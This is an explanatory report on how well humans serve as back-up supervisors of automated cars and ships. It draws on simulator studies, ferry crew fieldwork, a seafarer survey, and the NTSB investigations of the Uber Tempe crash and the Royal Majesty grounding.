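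In *Partially Automated Driving as a Fallback Level of High Automation*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues used a moving simulator at BMW. Thirty-two employees travelled at 120 km/h while repeatedly doing a search task on a screen. Six times in about 28 minutes, the car issued a request to monitor its driving because of uncertainty about something ahead. Some participants monitored only with their eyes, while others also put their hands on the wheel. Four of the six situations were harmless, including the first two. In the other two, a pedestrian or a piece of construction equipment began moving into the lane two seconds after the request, leaving the driver four seconds to act.

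Participants using the automation who intervened did so on average 2.11 seconds after the danger appeared, compared with 1.70 seconds in a group of 16 people driving by hand. Everyone in the manual group reacted. Participants who were only watching the automation did nothing in ten of 33 dangerous situations, and those with their hands on the wheel did nothing in two of 20, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.087). Some participants had expected the automation to deal with the danger, so they clearly trusted it too much after less than half an hour with it.

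An average reaction time leaves out people who never react. This matters for the largest collection of results, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which covers 520 mean or median takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The times run from the takeover request, or the danger itself, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. They averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

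They also compared conditions within the same study, which gives a better idea of what causes a delay.

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
| A takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |

The first row shows why takeover time does not measure ability alone. Drivers who have longer to respond use some of the extra time to check their mirrors or adjust their seats. A slow takeover may therefore be more careful than a fast one, which may end in violent braking. Ship operators given 60 seconds could likewise take longer than those given 20 and still do a better job.

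A statistical model allowed the researchers to combine several factors. It predicts the natural logarithm of takeover time, so each factor multiplies the time by a fixed amount. The model's starting case is a driver in an urgent situation who has been looking at a screen with both hands free and gets an audible alert. This driver takes 2.15 seconds. A handheld device multiplies the time by e^0.231, or 1.26, and other traffic that the driver has to consider multiplies it by 1.20. With both, the estimate is

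2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20 ≈ 3.3 seconds.

The third row of the table points to a problem with the evidence. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, so many of the recorded takeovers came from drivers who had just practised. The ship experiment has a similar weakness. Participants always faced the emergency with a handover before they had to detect a problem unaided, so by then they knew what sort of problem to expect.

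### Hands on the wheel are not enough

A driver can grab the wheel almost by reflex, but choosing which way to turn it requires knowing where the other cars are and how fast they are moving. Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, measured some of the steps in taking over from the automation separately. They put 60 drivers aged 20 to 76 in a simulator, in four groups. One group drove by hand, one monitored the automation, one read newspaper articles on a tablet and one played Tetris.

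After the takeover request, it took the following times for 90% of the highly distracted drivers to complete each step:

| Step | Time after the request |
|---|---|
| First look at the road | 3–4 s |
| Hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 s |
| Automation switched off | 7–8 s |
| First looks at the mirror and speedometer | 12–15 s |

At 120 km/h, a car travels about 230 metres in seven seconds and 500 metres in 15. Some of these drivers were therefore in control for several seconds before they had checked for a car beside them. Rødseth and Wennersberg's figure of about seven seconds for car drivers matches the time these drivers took to return their hands and feet to the controls, but it looks too low as an estimate of how long an operator needs to understand a situation.

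The later times may not show when drivers understood the traffic around them, since a driver can look in a mirror without taking in what is there and may still misjudge another car's speed. Drivers who had been steering all along also took several seconds to make these checks. The distracted drivers were up to five seconds slower, so distraction accounts for only part of the 12 to 15 seconds.

Slower checks did not lead to obviously worse driving. Kuehn and colleagues found that drivers who had used the automation braked for a sudden danger as quickly as manual drivers and kept as far from the car in front. Collisions and critical situations were about as common in both cases. The automation helped by staying active until the driver took over. Some drivers did not take over within ten seconds, so the automation stopped the car.

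The group that monitored the automation is the most relevant to active back-up. These drivers put their hands on the wheel sooner than the distracted ones, and about 90% were holding it after 2.5 seconds. But after only about five minutes of automated driving, they reacted more slowly than manual drivers. Kuehn and colleagues mention early results from a second experiment with longer drives, in which people with no other task could not stay alert to their surroundings. Lack of sleep made the problem worse, but rested drivers had it too. These results are less reassuring than the ship experiment's finding about 30 minutes of monitoring, and they suggest that monitoring alone is a poor way to keep a back-up ready.

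Later car studies have paid more attention to whether drivers have enough time. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes an experiment at Delft University of Technology in which drivers also rated how much more or less time they would have liked, up to ten seconds either way. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), 37 participants had 4, 8 or 12 seconds to take over while a countdown showed the time left. The researchers recorded eye movements and brain activity to track participants' situation awareness, which a steering-wheel sensor cannot measure.

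The link between takeover quality and the time available is still partly a hypothesis. The review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) recommends testing it with time limits from very short to excessively long, and judging each takeover by a combination of measures, including reaction time, closeness to a collision, steadiness of steering, workload and comfort. No ship experiment described here has tested such a range.

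### Remote drivers and drone monitors

Several recent experiments have studied people who watch or drive a vehicle remotely. This is closer to the work in an onshore control centre than sitting in an automated car, where a person can feel the vehicle brake.

In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people to monitor a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone. After about ten seconds of uneventful travel, up to three other vehicles converged on the one the participant was watching. Participants followed events on screens, through a vest that vibrated to show where the danger was, or through both. Each person completed 18 trials and rated their own situation awareness and workload.

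Participants reported less awareness and more work with the drone than with the car. They had to consider 14 possible sources of danger at three heights around the drone, but only eight around the car, all at ground level. They rated their awareness higher with the vest, even when the screens were off, and their workload did not increase. The drone result suggests that the number of vehicles one operator can supervise may depend on the kind of vehicle.

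The vest result is harder to apply to takeovers. Participants observed and reported but never took control, and the vest could vibrate in the right place only because the simulation supplied the danger's location. It would not have helped when the fjord ship's software misclassified a motorboat as a buoy. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison in which this kind of self-rating was more closely related to operators' confidence than to what they knew.

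Research on remote driving gives some idea of how much practice operators need. In *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025), safety drivers stepped in significantly more often when the remote driver had less than 200 km of experience. Harsh braking was one of the most frequent problems. At an average of 30 km/h, 200 km takes less than seven hours, so a company could provide it in a short training course. A passive back-up who drove only when called, for five minutes each time, would need 80 calls to get the same practice.

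Other experiments have focused on controls and displays. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) compared ways of guiding automated vehicles through road works, with 23 mostly young participants who each used a single monitor. The researchers regard their data as a best case and call for tests of prolonged work. *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026) reports a field test with a full-size vehicle. Participants, most with little or no experience of remote driving, steered it around an obstacle course three times, with a different view of the surroundings each time. Each session lasted about 45 minutes, including as much time as the participant wanted to get used to the vehicle. A test like this can show which view helps people steer accurately, but it does not include a sudden call to take control after a long wait.

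### Real stakes, long boredom and rare failures

The short wait is common to nearly all of these experiments.

| Experiment | Wait before the event | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 5 or 30 min | 20 or 60 s |
| Kuehn and colleagues | About 5 min | 10 s before the car stops itself |
| Gold and colleagues | About 4 min between situations | 4 s after the danger appears |
| *Your Interface, Your Control* | At least 1 min | 4, 8 or 12 s |
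| *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* | 30–60 s | 7 s |
| Wang and colleagues | About 10 s | No takeover |

Short waits suit studies of how people move their hands or where they look first. They also let researchers record several takeovers per participant, such as the nine in the Delft experiment. But a driver who has had eight requests in one session is hardly surprised by the ninth, so the results probably overstate how well an operator would respond after two months without a request.

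The lack of real danger could bias results in either direction. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues point out that people may feel less at risk in a simulator and therefore react more slowly. Participants who know that a researcher is watching may also try harder than they would on an ordinary night shift. A false alarm has no consequences for them, whereas an operator may hesitate to stop a real ferry because they would have to explain the delay to passengers and managers. Kuehn and colleagues cite evidence that takeover times in simulators correlate well with those in real cars. Such a correlation is better evidence for comparisons between conditions than for an exact number of seconds in a safety rule.

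Rare failures are the hardest to study, because each participant can experience a first failure only once. If 32 operators each faced one and all handled it correctly, the true rate of operator error could still be as high as 9%, at the 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 1%, researchers would need about 300 operators to respond without a mistake. If each of them first worked a quiet month of 20 eight-hour shifts, the experiment would take 48,000 hours of monitoring. By comparison, the ferry experiment would total 16 hours if each of its 32 participants spent thirty minutes in it.

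## What has happened to crews and drivers who became the back-up?

Some Norwegian ferry crews have worked with automation for far longer than any simulator participant. Their car ferries have auto-crossing, which keeps the ferry on a fixed route by controlling its course and speed. Some also have auto-docking, which brings the ferry to the quay. The navigator starts the system and can take over at any time. Auto-crossing gives no collision warning and does not steer around other boats, according to Aalberg's *Increased autonomy of maritime transport*, a slide presentation of his doctoral research at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. The navigator must therefore pay full attention throughout the crossing, which is the duty of an active back-up.

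### Five operators and a start button

Veitch, Christensen and colleagues (2022), in *From captain to button-presser*, interviewed five operators on ferries that had recently received state-of-the-art automated navigation. They analysed the interviews using quantitative text analysis and grounded theory, in which researchers build categories from the interviews instead of starting with a hypothesis. The operators felt they were moving into a back-up role as the machine took over more of the work. They pressed a button to start the automation and intervened to stop it when something went wrong.

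The researchers linked this change to boredom, loss of skill, stretched resources and strained relations within the organisation. The first two would follow from Bainbridge's argument. The other two are harder to find in a simulator, because an experiment that tests one person at a time doesn't involve a crew or an organisation.

Five interviews are too few to show how common these effects are. The evidence for skill loss is also the operators' own impression, which may be right, rather than a test of how well they handle a ferry.

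*Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* (Veitch, Dybvik and colleagues, 2024), a later study by the same group, compares interviews with nine technology designers and five navigators from two partly automated ferries, and also draws on observations aboard one of the ferries. The navigators again called their role "backup" and described taking control as situations arose. The designers saw the navigator as part of a larger control system and gave little weight to skill and rules of thumb except in the most tightly controlled takeovers.

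This disagreement matters for design. If designers think of a takeover as a planned step, they will build a good alert for it. That alert won't help a navigator who takes over because a sailing boat looks about to turn. Seeing what the automation is about to do would help more. Veitch and colleagues therefore recommend making the system's computations more visible to the crew. The two papers may draw on the same five navigators, so it would be unwise to treat them as evidence from ten people.

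### Nine days aboard

For *Adopt or adapt?*, Aalberg, Wahl and Lamvik (2023) spent nine days on six ferries run by two companies on three routes. They interviewed 33 crew members (31 in some accounts of the project) and watched normal sailing, troubleshooting, handovers and coffee breaks. Crossings took about 10 to 25 minutes.

The crews used the automation in ways its designers had not planned. As a ferry nears the quay, an alarm prompts the navigator to take over or start auto-docking. If nobody responds, more alarms follow and the ferry eventually stops and holds its position. The safety procedure required navigators to take over at any alarm. One captain preferred to wait because the ferry then glided more smoothly into the dock. "I like to intervene at 3 to 4 alarms", he said. He believed everyone on the route did the same.

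The crews also used the automatic stop to hold the ferry still while they queued for the quay. A captain normally had to do this by constantly making small corrections. Some crews ignored the alarms on purpose so that the system would take over, which left them free to keep a lookout. They first tried this on a calm evening, but word spread from shift to shift and they did it in fog as well.

These captains knew where the ferry was and what it would do next, and they treated the alarms as a countdown, so they were not passive back-ups who had missed a call. Aalberg and colleagues still think waiting probably reduces the safety margin, because the ferry arrives faster. They are less sure about the deliberate stop. It relieves the captain at a difficult moment, but a captain cannot fully know how it might affect other connected systems. Another risk is that a new navigator could copy the habit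 of ignoring alarms without the experience that makes it tolerable.

New navigators learned mostly from colleagues. Only one of the three routes required them to take a formal course before using the automation. In one training session the researchers observed, a captain had a newcomer sail both with and without auto-crossing. The crew had decided for themselves that trainees must master autopilot, auto-crossing and manual sailing. This is a sensible way to guard against skill loss, but it depends on the judgement of whoever is in charge aboard.

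*Does it do the same as we would?* (Aalberg, Holen and colleagues, 2024) also draws on interviews and observations from automated ferries. Officers were sceptical at first, came to trust the systems and sometimes relied on them too much. They judged the automation by whether it sailed as a good seafarer would, which they could decide only after using it themselves. In Aalberg's slides, one officer praises auto-crossing because everyone on the bridge can concentrate on keeping watch while the system steers.

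This account is much more positive than the one from the five operators. Differences between the ferries or interviewers may explain the contrast, as may the amount of work each group still had. If a ferry takes 20 minutes to cross, spends ten minutes at each quay and is docked by hand, its navigators make 16 dockings in an eight-hour shift. The onshore operator in the earlier example got one call in 42 shifts. If a ferry also docks itself, its crew loses most of that practice unless they choose to keep docking by hand.

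### What 7,000 seafarers expect

Aalberg worked with the Norwegian Maritime Authority and the consultancy Safetec to analyse a 2023 survey that drew about 7,000 responses from seafarers on Norwegian ships. On a scale from one to five, 2,016 bridge officers rated their trust in the automation they already had at 4.08 on average. Among all the seafarers, trust in greater autonomy averaged 2.19. Crews on domestic ferries were among those who trusted greater autonomy least, even though the ferry officers interviewed aboard had come to trust their own systems.

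The two averages are only partly comparable because they come from different groups responding to different statements. The first scale included "I can rely on the automated shipboard systems", while the second measured agreement that autonomous vessels would make seafaring safer. Someone who thinks autonomous ships would be exactly as safe as present ones should disagree with the second statement, so the low score shows that seafarers doubt the promised improvement, but not necessarily that they expect more accidents.

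Half of the bridge officers, 1,009 people, also wrote in their own words about what matters for safe automation. Aalberg and Trond Kongsvik identified 12 topics in these answers, using a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* reported the results in March 2026. Officers asked who would evacuate passengers, who would do the maintenance and how a ship would cope with a total power cut. One did not want to meet an autonomous ship in waves above four metres if it did not take the "bad weather route" that experienced crews use.

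Aalberg was surprised that many officers worried most about themselves. They feared becoming mentally lazy from just sitting there, and losing the skill to manoeuvre in bad weather or handle a crisis. Their answers are a useful list of situations for designers to test. They can't show how often the problems occur, and officers with strong concerns may have been more willing to write an answer.

The fears and the experience on the ferries overlap only partly.

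| Subject | What officers fear | What crews have reported or researchers have seen |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Navigators who never sail by hand will not be ready to take over | Five operators reported losing skill, but nobody tested their ship handling |
| Attention | Crews will become lazy and wait for alarms | Some operators reported boredom, while others said they could keep a better lookout |
| Trust | Crews will depend too much on the technology | Captains let several alarms pass before taking over |
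| Emergencies | Too few people will be available for an evacuation or a power cut | A crew dealt with a charging port that would not open, a much milder problem |

### Does pride explain the mistrust?

*Pride and mistrust?* (Aalberg, 2024) tested whether professional commitment was related to trust in autonomy among 2,016 bridge officers. About half gave the highest possible scores for commitment. More committed officers trusted autonomy less, especially if they were young, but the statistical model explained little of the variation in trust.

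Aalberg's slides put the drop in trust at 21% for each extra point of commitment. Take the average trust score of 2.19 as a starting point. A person one point less committed than average would then be expected to score about

2.19 / 0.79 ≈ 2.8,

which is still below the middle of the scale. The calculation is rough, because 2.19 is the average for all seafarers and the 21% applies to bridge officers. But it suggests that pride adds to a scepticism that less committed officers share.

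Officers have reasons besides pride to doubt autonomous ships. Few such ships exist, and Norwegian SciTech News' *Proud seafarers have strong doubts about the safety of autonomous ships* notes that opinions about them may rest on rumours and vague impressions. Officers can also turn an autopilot on and off as they wish, a choice they would lose on an uncrewed ship. Fear of unemployment could be another reason, but the survey did not ask about it, and Aalberg saw little sign of it in the ferry interviews. In his doctoral thesis, *Safety Implications of Maritime Bridge Officers' Trust in Automated and Autonomous Technology* (2026), he argues that some of the mistrust may reflect an unspoken worry that seamanship will be pushed aside.

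Pride could also lead people to play down some problems. A captain may be embarrassed to admit to boredom or clumsy steering, so interviews may understate both. But a captain who ignores alarms until the fourth may regard this as good seamanship and be happy to talk about it. *New technology may weaken seafarers' professional judgment*, from Norwegian SciTech News, describes opposition to irrelevant rules, or rules written on land, as almost part of a seafarer's identity. The interviews may therefore reveal clever departures from procedure more readily than ordinary lapses.

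### The crash in Tempe

Car drivers have been the back-up on public roads too, and one crash is unusually well documented. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The main account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Its staff had the car's sensor data and video from inside and outside the car.

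The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for 19 minutes with one operator, or safety driver, behind the wheel. It was approaching the crash site at about 45 mph (72 km/h). The woman was crossing the road outside a pedestrian crossing. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away.

| Seconds before impact | How the software interpreted the pedestrian | What happened |
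|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | The operator had just looked down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, standing still | No response |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, standing still | No response |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, driving along the next lane | The car came out of a bend |
| 3.8–2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | No response |
| 2.6–2.5 | Bicycle, first still, then moving along the next lane | No response |
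| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's path | The software planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | It was too late to steer around, and the software suppressed braking for one second |
| About 1 | Bicycle, in the car's path | The operator looked up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | An alert sounded and the software began a plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle, in the car's path | The operator turned the wheel |

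The software detected the woman in good time but never identified that she was crossing the road. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions and treated her as a new object with no history of movement. If it classified her as a vehicle in a lane, it predicted that she would travel along that lane. Its designers had also made no provision for pedestrians intending to cross the road away from a crossing, although operators said they regularly encountered such pedestrians.

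Uber's engineers added the one-second suppression because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It gave the software time to check the danger and the operator time to take over, but no alert sounded when it began. If the permitted braking could not prevent the crash after that second, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

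That alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was less than four metres from the woman. Earlier on the same trip, the system had warned the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. A passive back-up with the same response time could not have acted before the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h), and the operator braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

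### What the operator was doing

The operator had placed her phone low in the centre console before setting off. According to the streaming service's records, her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip. During the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, she looked down towards the console 34% of the time. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before impact.

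The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator could have stopped the car in time to prevent the death by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend. It counted from the end of the bend because drivers in a bend do not usually look beyond their own lane. The car left the bend 3.9 seconds before impact, with the pedestrian in view about 74 metres ahead.

That limit is cautious, because it requires the car to have stopped by the moment of the original impact. A braking car takes longer to cover the same distance, so a slightly later response would also have worked. In the BMW simulator described earlier, people who were supervising automation and did intervene took 2.11 seconds on average. At 20 metres per second, that would have left an operator in Tempe with

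74 − (2.11 × 20) ≈ 32 metres.

With the braking that police measured at the site, the car needed about 22. An average response would therefore have been enough if full braking followed at once, but some people in that experiment never reacted. The NTSB's conclusion that an attentive operator would "likely" have had enough time seems right, as long as "likely" is not taken to mean "certainly".

### How Uber had arranged supervision

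Formally, the operator was an active back-up. Uber required her to monitor the road and the automation, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and intervene in emergencies. She had completed at least three weeks of training and driven this route 73 times with the automation on. She had no reprimands, and the company had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

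Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people. One watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier. The company gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB concluded that the remaining operator had more to do and no second person to notice a danger or a lapse. The operator also had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

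Every car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company used them to identify 18 operators who had broken its ban on phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Most reviews of the recordings followed a report of possible misconduct. Nobody had reported this operator, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed her videos.

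Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking while its software was driving, because the two systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. This built-in back-up might therefore have saved her even if the operator did nothing.

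The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency, the pedestrian's crossing, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. When Uber resumed tests nine months later, it put two people in each car again, added a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift.

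### Failures that people caught

Supervising crews and drivers also prevent accidents, usually without leaving much trace. A ferry's auto-crossing system cannot avoid other boats, so someone on the bridge has to act whenever the ferry must give way. This happens in ordinary traffic, and a successful manoeuvre looks like normal sailing.

The charging failure is known only because researchers were aboard. A charging port would not open, and the captain called the chief engineer to start troubleshooting. There was no time to charge, so the captain decided to use the back-up diesel engines for the next crossing. He then phoned a sister ship to warn its captain, and the two discussed which of the duplicate charging buttons caused fewer problems. Aalberg and colleagues observed that crews passed on most of this knowledge orally and wrote little of it down.

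Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and other incidents involving test cars under automation. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. In one of the other four, an oncoming car entered the test car's lane, and the operator took control and steered clear of it but hit a parked car. If the parking space had been empty, the operator's intervention would have succeeded completely and would not have been counted among the 37.

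Uber asked operators to label their takeovers. After each one, the tablet showed two icons for ten seconds, one for a potentially hazardous situation and one for odd but harmless behaviour by the automation. Such a log is better than nothing, but it depends on a person who has just had a fright pressing the right icon in time. Even a correct label does not establish that a crash would have followed. To find out, someone has to rerun the situation without the takeover, and companies have less reason to do so when nobody was hurt.

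Without a count of the times operators prevented a crash, nobody can work out how reliable a human back-up is. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. Consider two invented rates at which an operator might have needed to prevent a serious crash. If the need arose once in every 500 trips, there would have been 100 such occasions, and one failure would mean that operators succeeded 99% of the time. If it arose once in every 25,000 trips, there would have been two occasions and a success rate of 50%. Either rate is consistent with the single death on record.

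Harmless lapses also go uncounted. The operator's 26.5-second look at the console had no consequences, and nobody would have counted it if she had not hit someone later that evening. A fair estimate would have to include both these lapses and the takeovers that worked.

### What each kind of evidence can establish about cause

Interviews can uncover practices that nobody thought to measure. An experimenter timing responses to a docking alarm might have classed the ferry captain as slow, when he was deliberately waiting. But people's accounts of what they did can be wrong. The operator in Tempe told investigators that she had been using the company's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed that she had not. She had much more to lose than a ferry captain talking to a researcher, but researchers usually have no such data to check a captain's account.

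The ferry interviews also cannot separate the effects of auto-crossing from those of other new equipment. The ferries in Aalberg's fieldwork had battery propulsion, charging equipment and automatic mooring as well as auto-crossing, so a crew that feels overloaded may be struggling with the batteries. A comparison with crews whose ferries have the same batteries but no auto-crossing would help to separate the two.

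The survey answers linking commitment to mistrust were collected at one time, so they don't show what causes the link. Pride may make officers suspicious of autonomy, or the prospect of autonomy may make them more protective of their profession. Following the same officers before and after their ships receive new automation could show which change comes first.

Accident reports can establish the order of events in a single case, often to a fraction of a second, and investigators can test what would have happened if one thing had been different. The Tempe report makes a strong case that looking at the road would probably have prevented the death, but it is less conclusive about why the operator looked away. The NTSB treated her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system poorly because it seldom fails. Plenty of earlier research supported that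 view, and the NTSB had also identified too much trust in automation among the crew on watch when the passenger ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground in 1995. But the Tempe operator put her phone in the console before the drive began, and people look at phones in ordinary cars too. To find out how much the automation contributed, investigators would need to count how often operators look away from the road in a random sample of uneventful trips, with the automation on and off.

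## What are invisible interactions between subsystems, and what do they do to a back-up?

An invisible interaction is an effect of one subsystem on another that the operator's displays do not show and the designers may not have foreseen. It is harder to notice than the danger in Tempe, which the operator could have seen by looking through the windscreen, because both subsystems seem to be working. The phrase is not an established technical term. The nearest equivalent is the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of unexpected interactions between the parts of industrial systems, which *Beyond Normal Accidents* summarises as leading to events that are "either not visible or not immediately comprehensible".

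### Accidents in which every part works

Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. A system has what he called interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or expected. *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary on the patient-safety website PSNet, describes this as a state in which no single operator can immediately foresee what an action will do. A system is tightly coupled if its parts depend closely on one another and its processes cannot wait while people work out what is happening.

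In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow contrasts a dam with a chemical plant. When part of a dam fails, people can understand what has happened, even if they cannot fix it. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault in one place can show up as a strange temperature somewhere else. This interactive complexity lengthens the time a back-up operator needs to understand the situation, which is part of TMR. Tight coupling shortens the response deadline, TDL.

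Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable, or "normal", in systems with both properties. He also warned that extra alarms and safeguards add complexity and may help create new kinds of accident. The publisher's description of *Normal Accidents* mentions Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is more hopeful about what engineers can do. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson (2004) accepts that describing an accident as a chain of events works well when physical parts fail in a fairly simple system, but she argues that newer systems are stretching that approach to its limits. The trade magazine Control quotes her as saying that "accidents are occurring even though nothing failed". A second pump helps if the first one breaks, but not if the first one runs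 exactly as specified when another subsystem needs it to stop. Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control.

According to a passage by Leveson quoted in *System safety* (2018), defence engineers learned from early aerospace accidents that standard safety methods could miss problems between components. They had applied those methods to complex new systems, and the problems "went unnoticed until it was too late". *Controlling interactions at the system-level*, a University of York guide for developers of robots and autonomous systems, also warns that a combination of elements may behave unsafely even when each element meets its own requirements.

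Perrow's claim that such accidents are inevitable is hard to test, because he could always say that a complex system with a clean record had been lucky so far. His argument is a reason for a shipping company to build a simpler ship, and Leveson's is a reason to analyse the interactions before the ship sails. On either view, a display showing that each component works is weak evidence that the whole ship is safe.

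### Three ways a ferry can surprise its operator

A small battery-powered ferry might have an operator ashore, a collision-avoidance system that sets its course and speed, and a power manager that distributes the electricity.

One subsystem can change the inputs or conditions on which another depends. For example, when the battery is low, the power manager halves the available thrust to keep a reserve, but the collision-avoidance system still plans its manoeuvres as if it had full thrust. The battery is within its limits, the thrusters deliver what the power manager allows, and the collision-avoidance system has a valid plan.

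Two controllers can also interpret the same situation differently. Suppose the ferry slows down for a kayak in mid-channel, and the collision-avoidance system will soon need both batteries to hold the ferry against the current. The power manager's software treats low speed as a sign that the ferry has reached the quay, so it disconnects one battery. Uber's engineers switched off Volvo's emergency braking to prevent this sort of conflict, but that left the car without its protection.

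Finally, a mode that the operator does not know is active can change the effect of the operator's command. The operator takes the joystick and orders full astern, but the power-saving mode also applies to manual commands, so the ferry slows at half the expected rate. The operator may suspect the joystick, the data link or a thruster before thinking of the battery.

Designers can easily miss the power manager when they think about autonomy. *Marine autonomous surface ship control system configuration* (2019) notes that definitions of ship autonomy mostly cover navigation, although a ship also has propulsion, electrical and cargo systems. It recommends treating the ship as one system of connected subsystems.

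### How the *Royal Majesty* left its course

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at midday on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. The following evening it ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) reconstructs how this happened.

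About 52 minutes after departure, the cable from the GPS antenna came loose at its connector. The satellite signal returned briefly and then disappeared for the rest of the voyage. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates the ship's position from its last known position, its heading and its speed. This estimate did not allow for the wind and current that were pushing the ship west.

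The receiver gave four signs of the change.

| What the receiver did | Why it did not help |
|---|---|
| It chirped for one second | It was in the chart room, away from the officers' main console |
| It showed "DR" and "SOL" in small letters | Officers read positions off the same screen, apparently without noticing the letters |
| It marked its data as invalid | The autopilot's software did not check that mark |
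| It closed a switch meant for an external alarm | Nobody had connected an alarm |

The invisible interaction, in the third row, was between Raytheon's receiver and STN Atlas's autopilot. The industry's data standard had no code for dead reckoning as a receiver's operating mode, so Raytheon's designers kept the "GPS" label and relied on marking the data invalid. STN Atlas's designers expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blank fields, stop transmitting or repeat the same position, any of which would have led to a warning. Instead, the autopilot received plausible, changing positions labelled "GPS" and steered by them.

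STN Atlas said nobody had told it that the receiver would switch to dead reckoning. The NTSB still thought the company should have programmed the autopilot to recognize the mark for invalid data, because STN Atlas claimed to support the standard that included that mark.

The *Royal Majesty* accident only partly fits Leveson's category of accidents in which nothing failed, because a cable came loose. But the loose cable deprived the ship of only one source of information. The radar and depth sounder still worked, and so did Loran-C, an older system that found the ship's position from land-based radio stations. Losing that source became dangerous because two working devices handled the loss differently.

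### Checks that shared the same error

The autopilot had an alarm for bad position data. It did its own dead reckoning and compared the result with the position from the receiver. If they differed by more than 200 metres, a loud alarm sounded. After the cable came loose, both calculations used the same gyrocompass and the same speed measurements. If *e* is the error caused by wind and current, the alarm was in effect calculating

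(true position + *e*) − (true position + *e*) ≈ 0.

The error cancels out whether it is 200 metres or 17 miles, so the alarm could not detect the drift, however carefully the crew had set it.

A comparison with an independent position would have revealed the drift. The ship drifted 17 miles in about 33 hours, at roughly half a knot, so it was 200 metres off course within 13 minutes. Loran-C was less accurate near Bermuda, where officers expected it to differ from GPS by up to a mile, so a 200-metre limit would have caused false alarms there. But the drift would have exceeded even a two-mile limit after about four hours, more than a day before the grounding. The NTSB concluded that an alarm comparing the two receivers might have prevented the accident.

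The officers' checks had the same problem. The master required them to plot the ship's position on a chart every hour, but they took the positions from the GPS receiver, so each plot agreed with the electronic map and seemed to confirm it. The chief officer testified that he had compared GPS with Loran-C at 17:00 and 18:00 that day and found them only about a mile apart. By then the real difference should have been much larger, and the NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately cross-checking the two.

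Past experience also misled the crew. They knew a fault called "chopping", in which poor GPS reception made the radar map jump about and usually set off the loud position alarm. A quiet alarm and a steady map therefore suggested that GPS was working. Officers had also learned by trial and error that the button for acknowledging the alarm had different effects in different autopilot modes. They switched modes before pressing it, because otherwise the autopilot accepted the wrong position.

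That evening, the chief officer saw a radar target about when and where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the right one, but glare from the setting sun kept him from checking by eye. According to a *Book Review* of Perrow's work, operators make a tentative judgement, form a picture of the situation from it and keep that picture as long as the first results agree with it. For the officers, the radar target was one such result.

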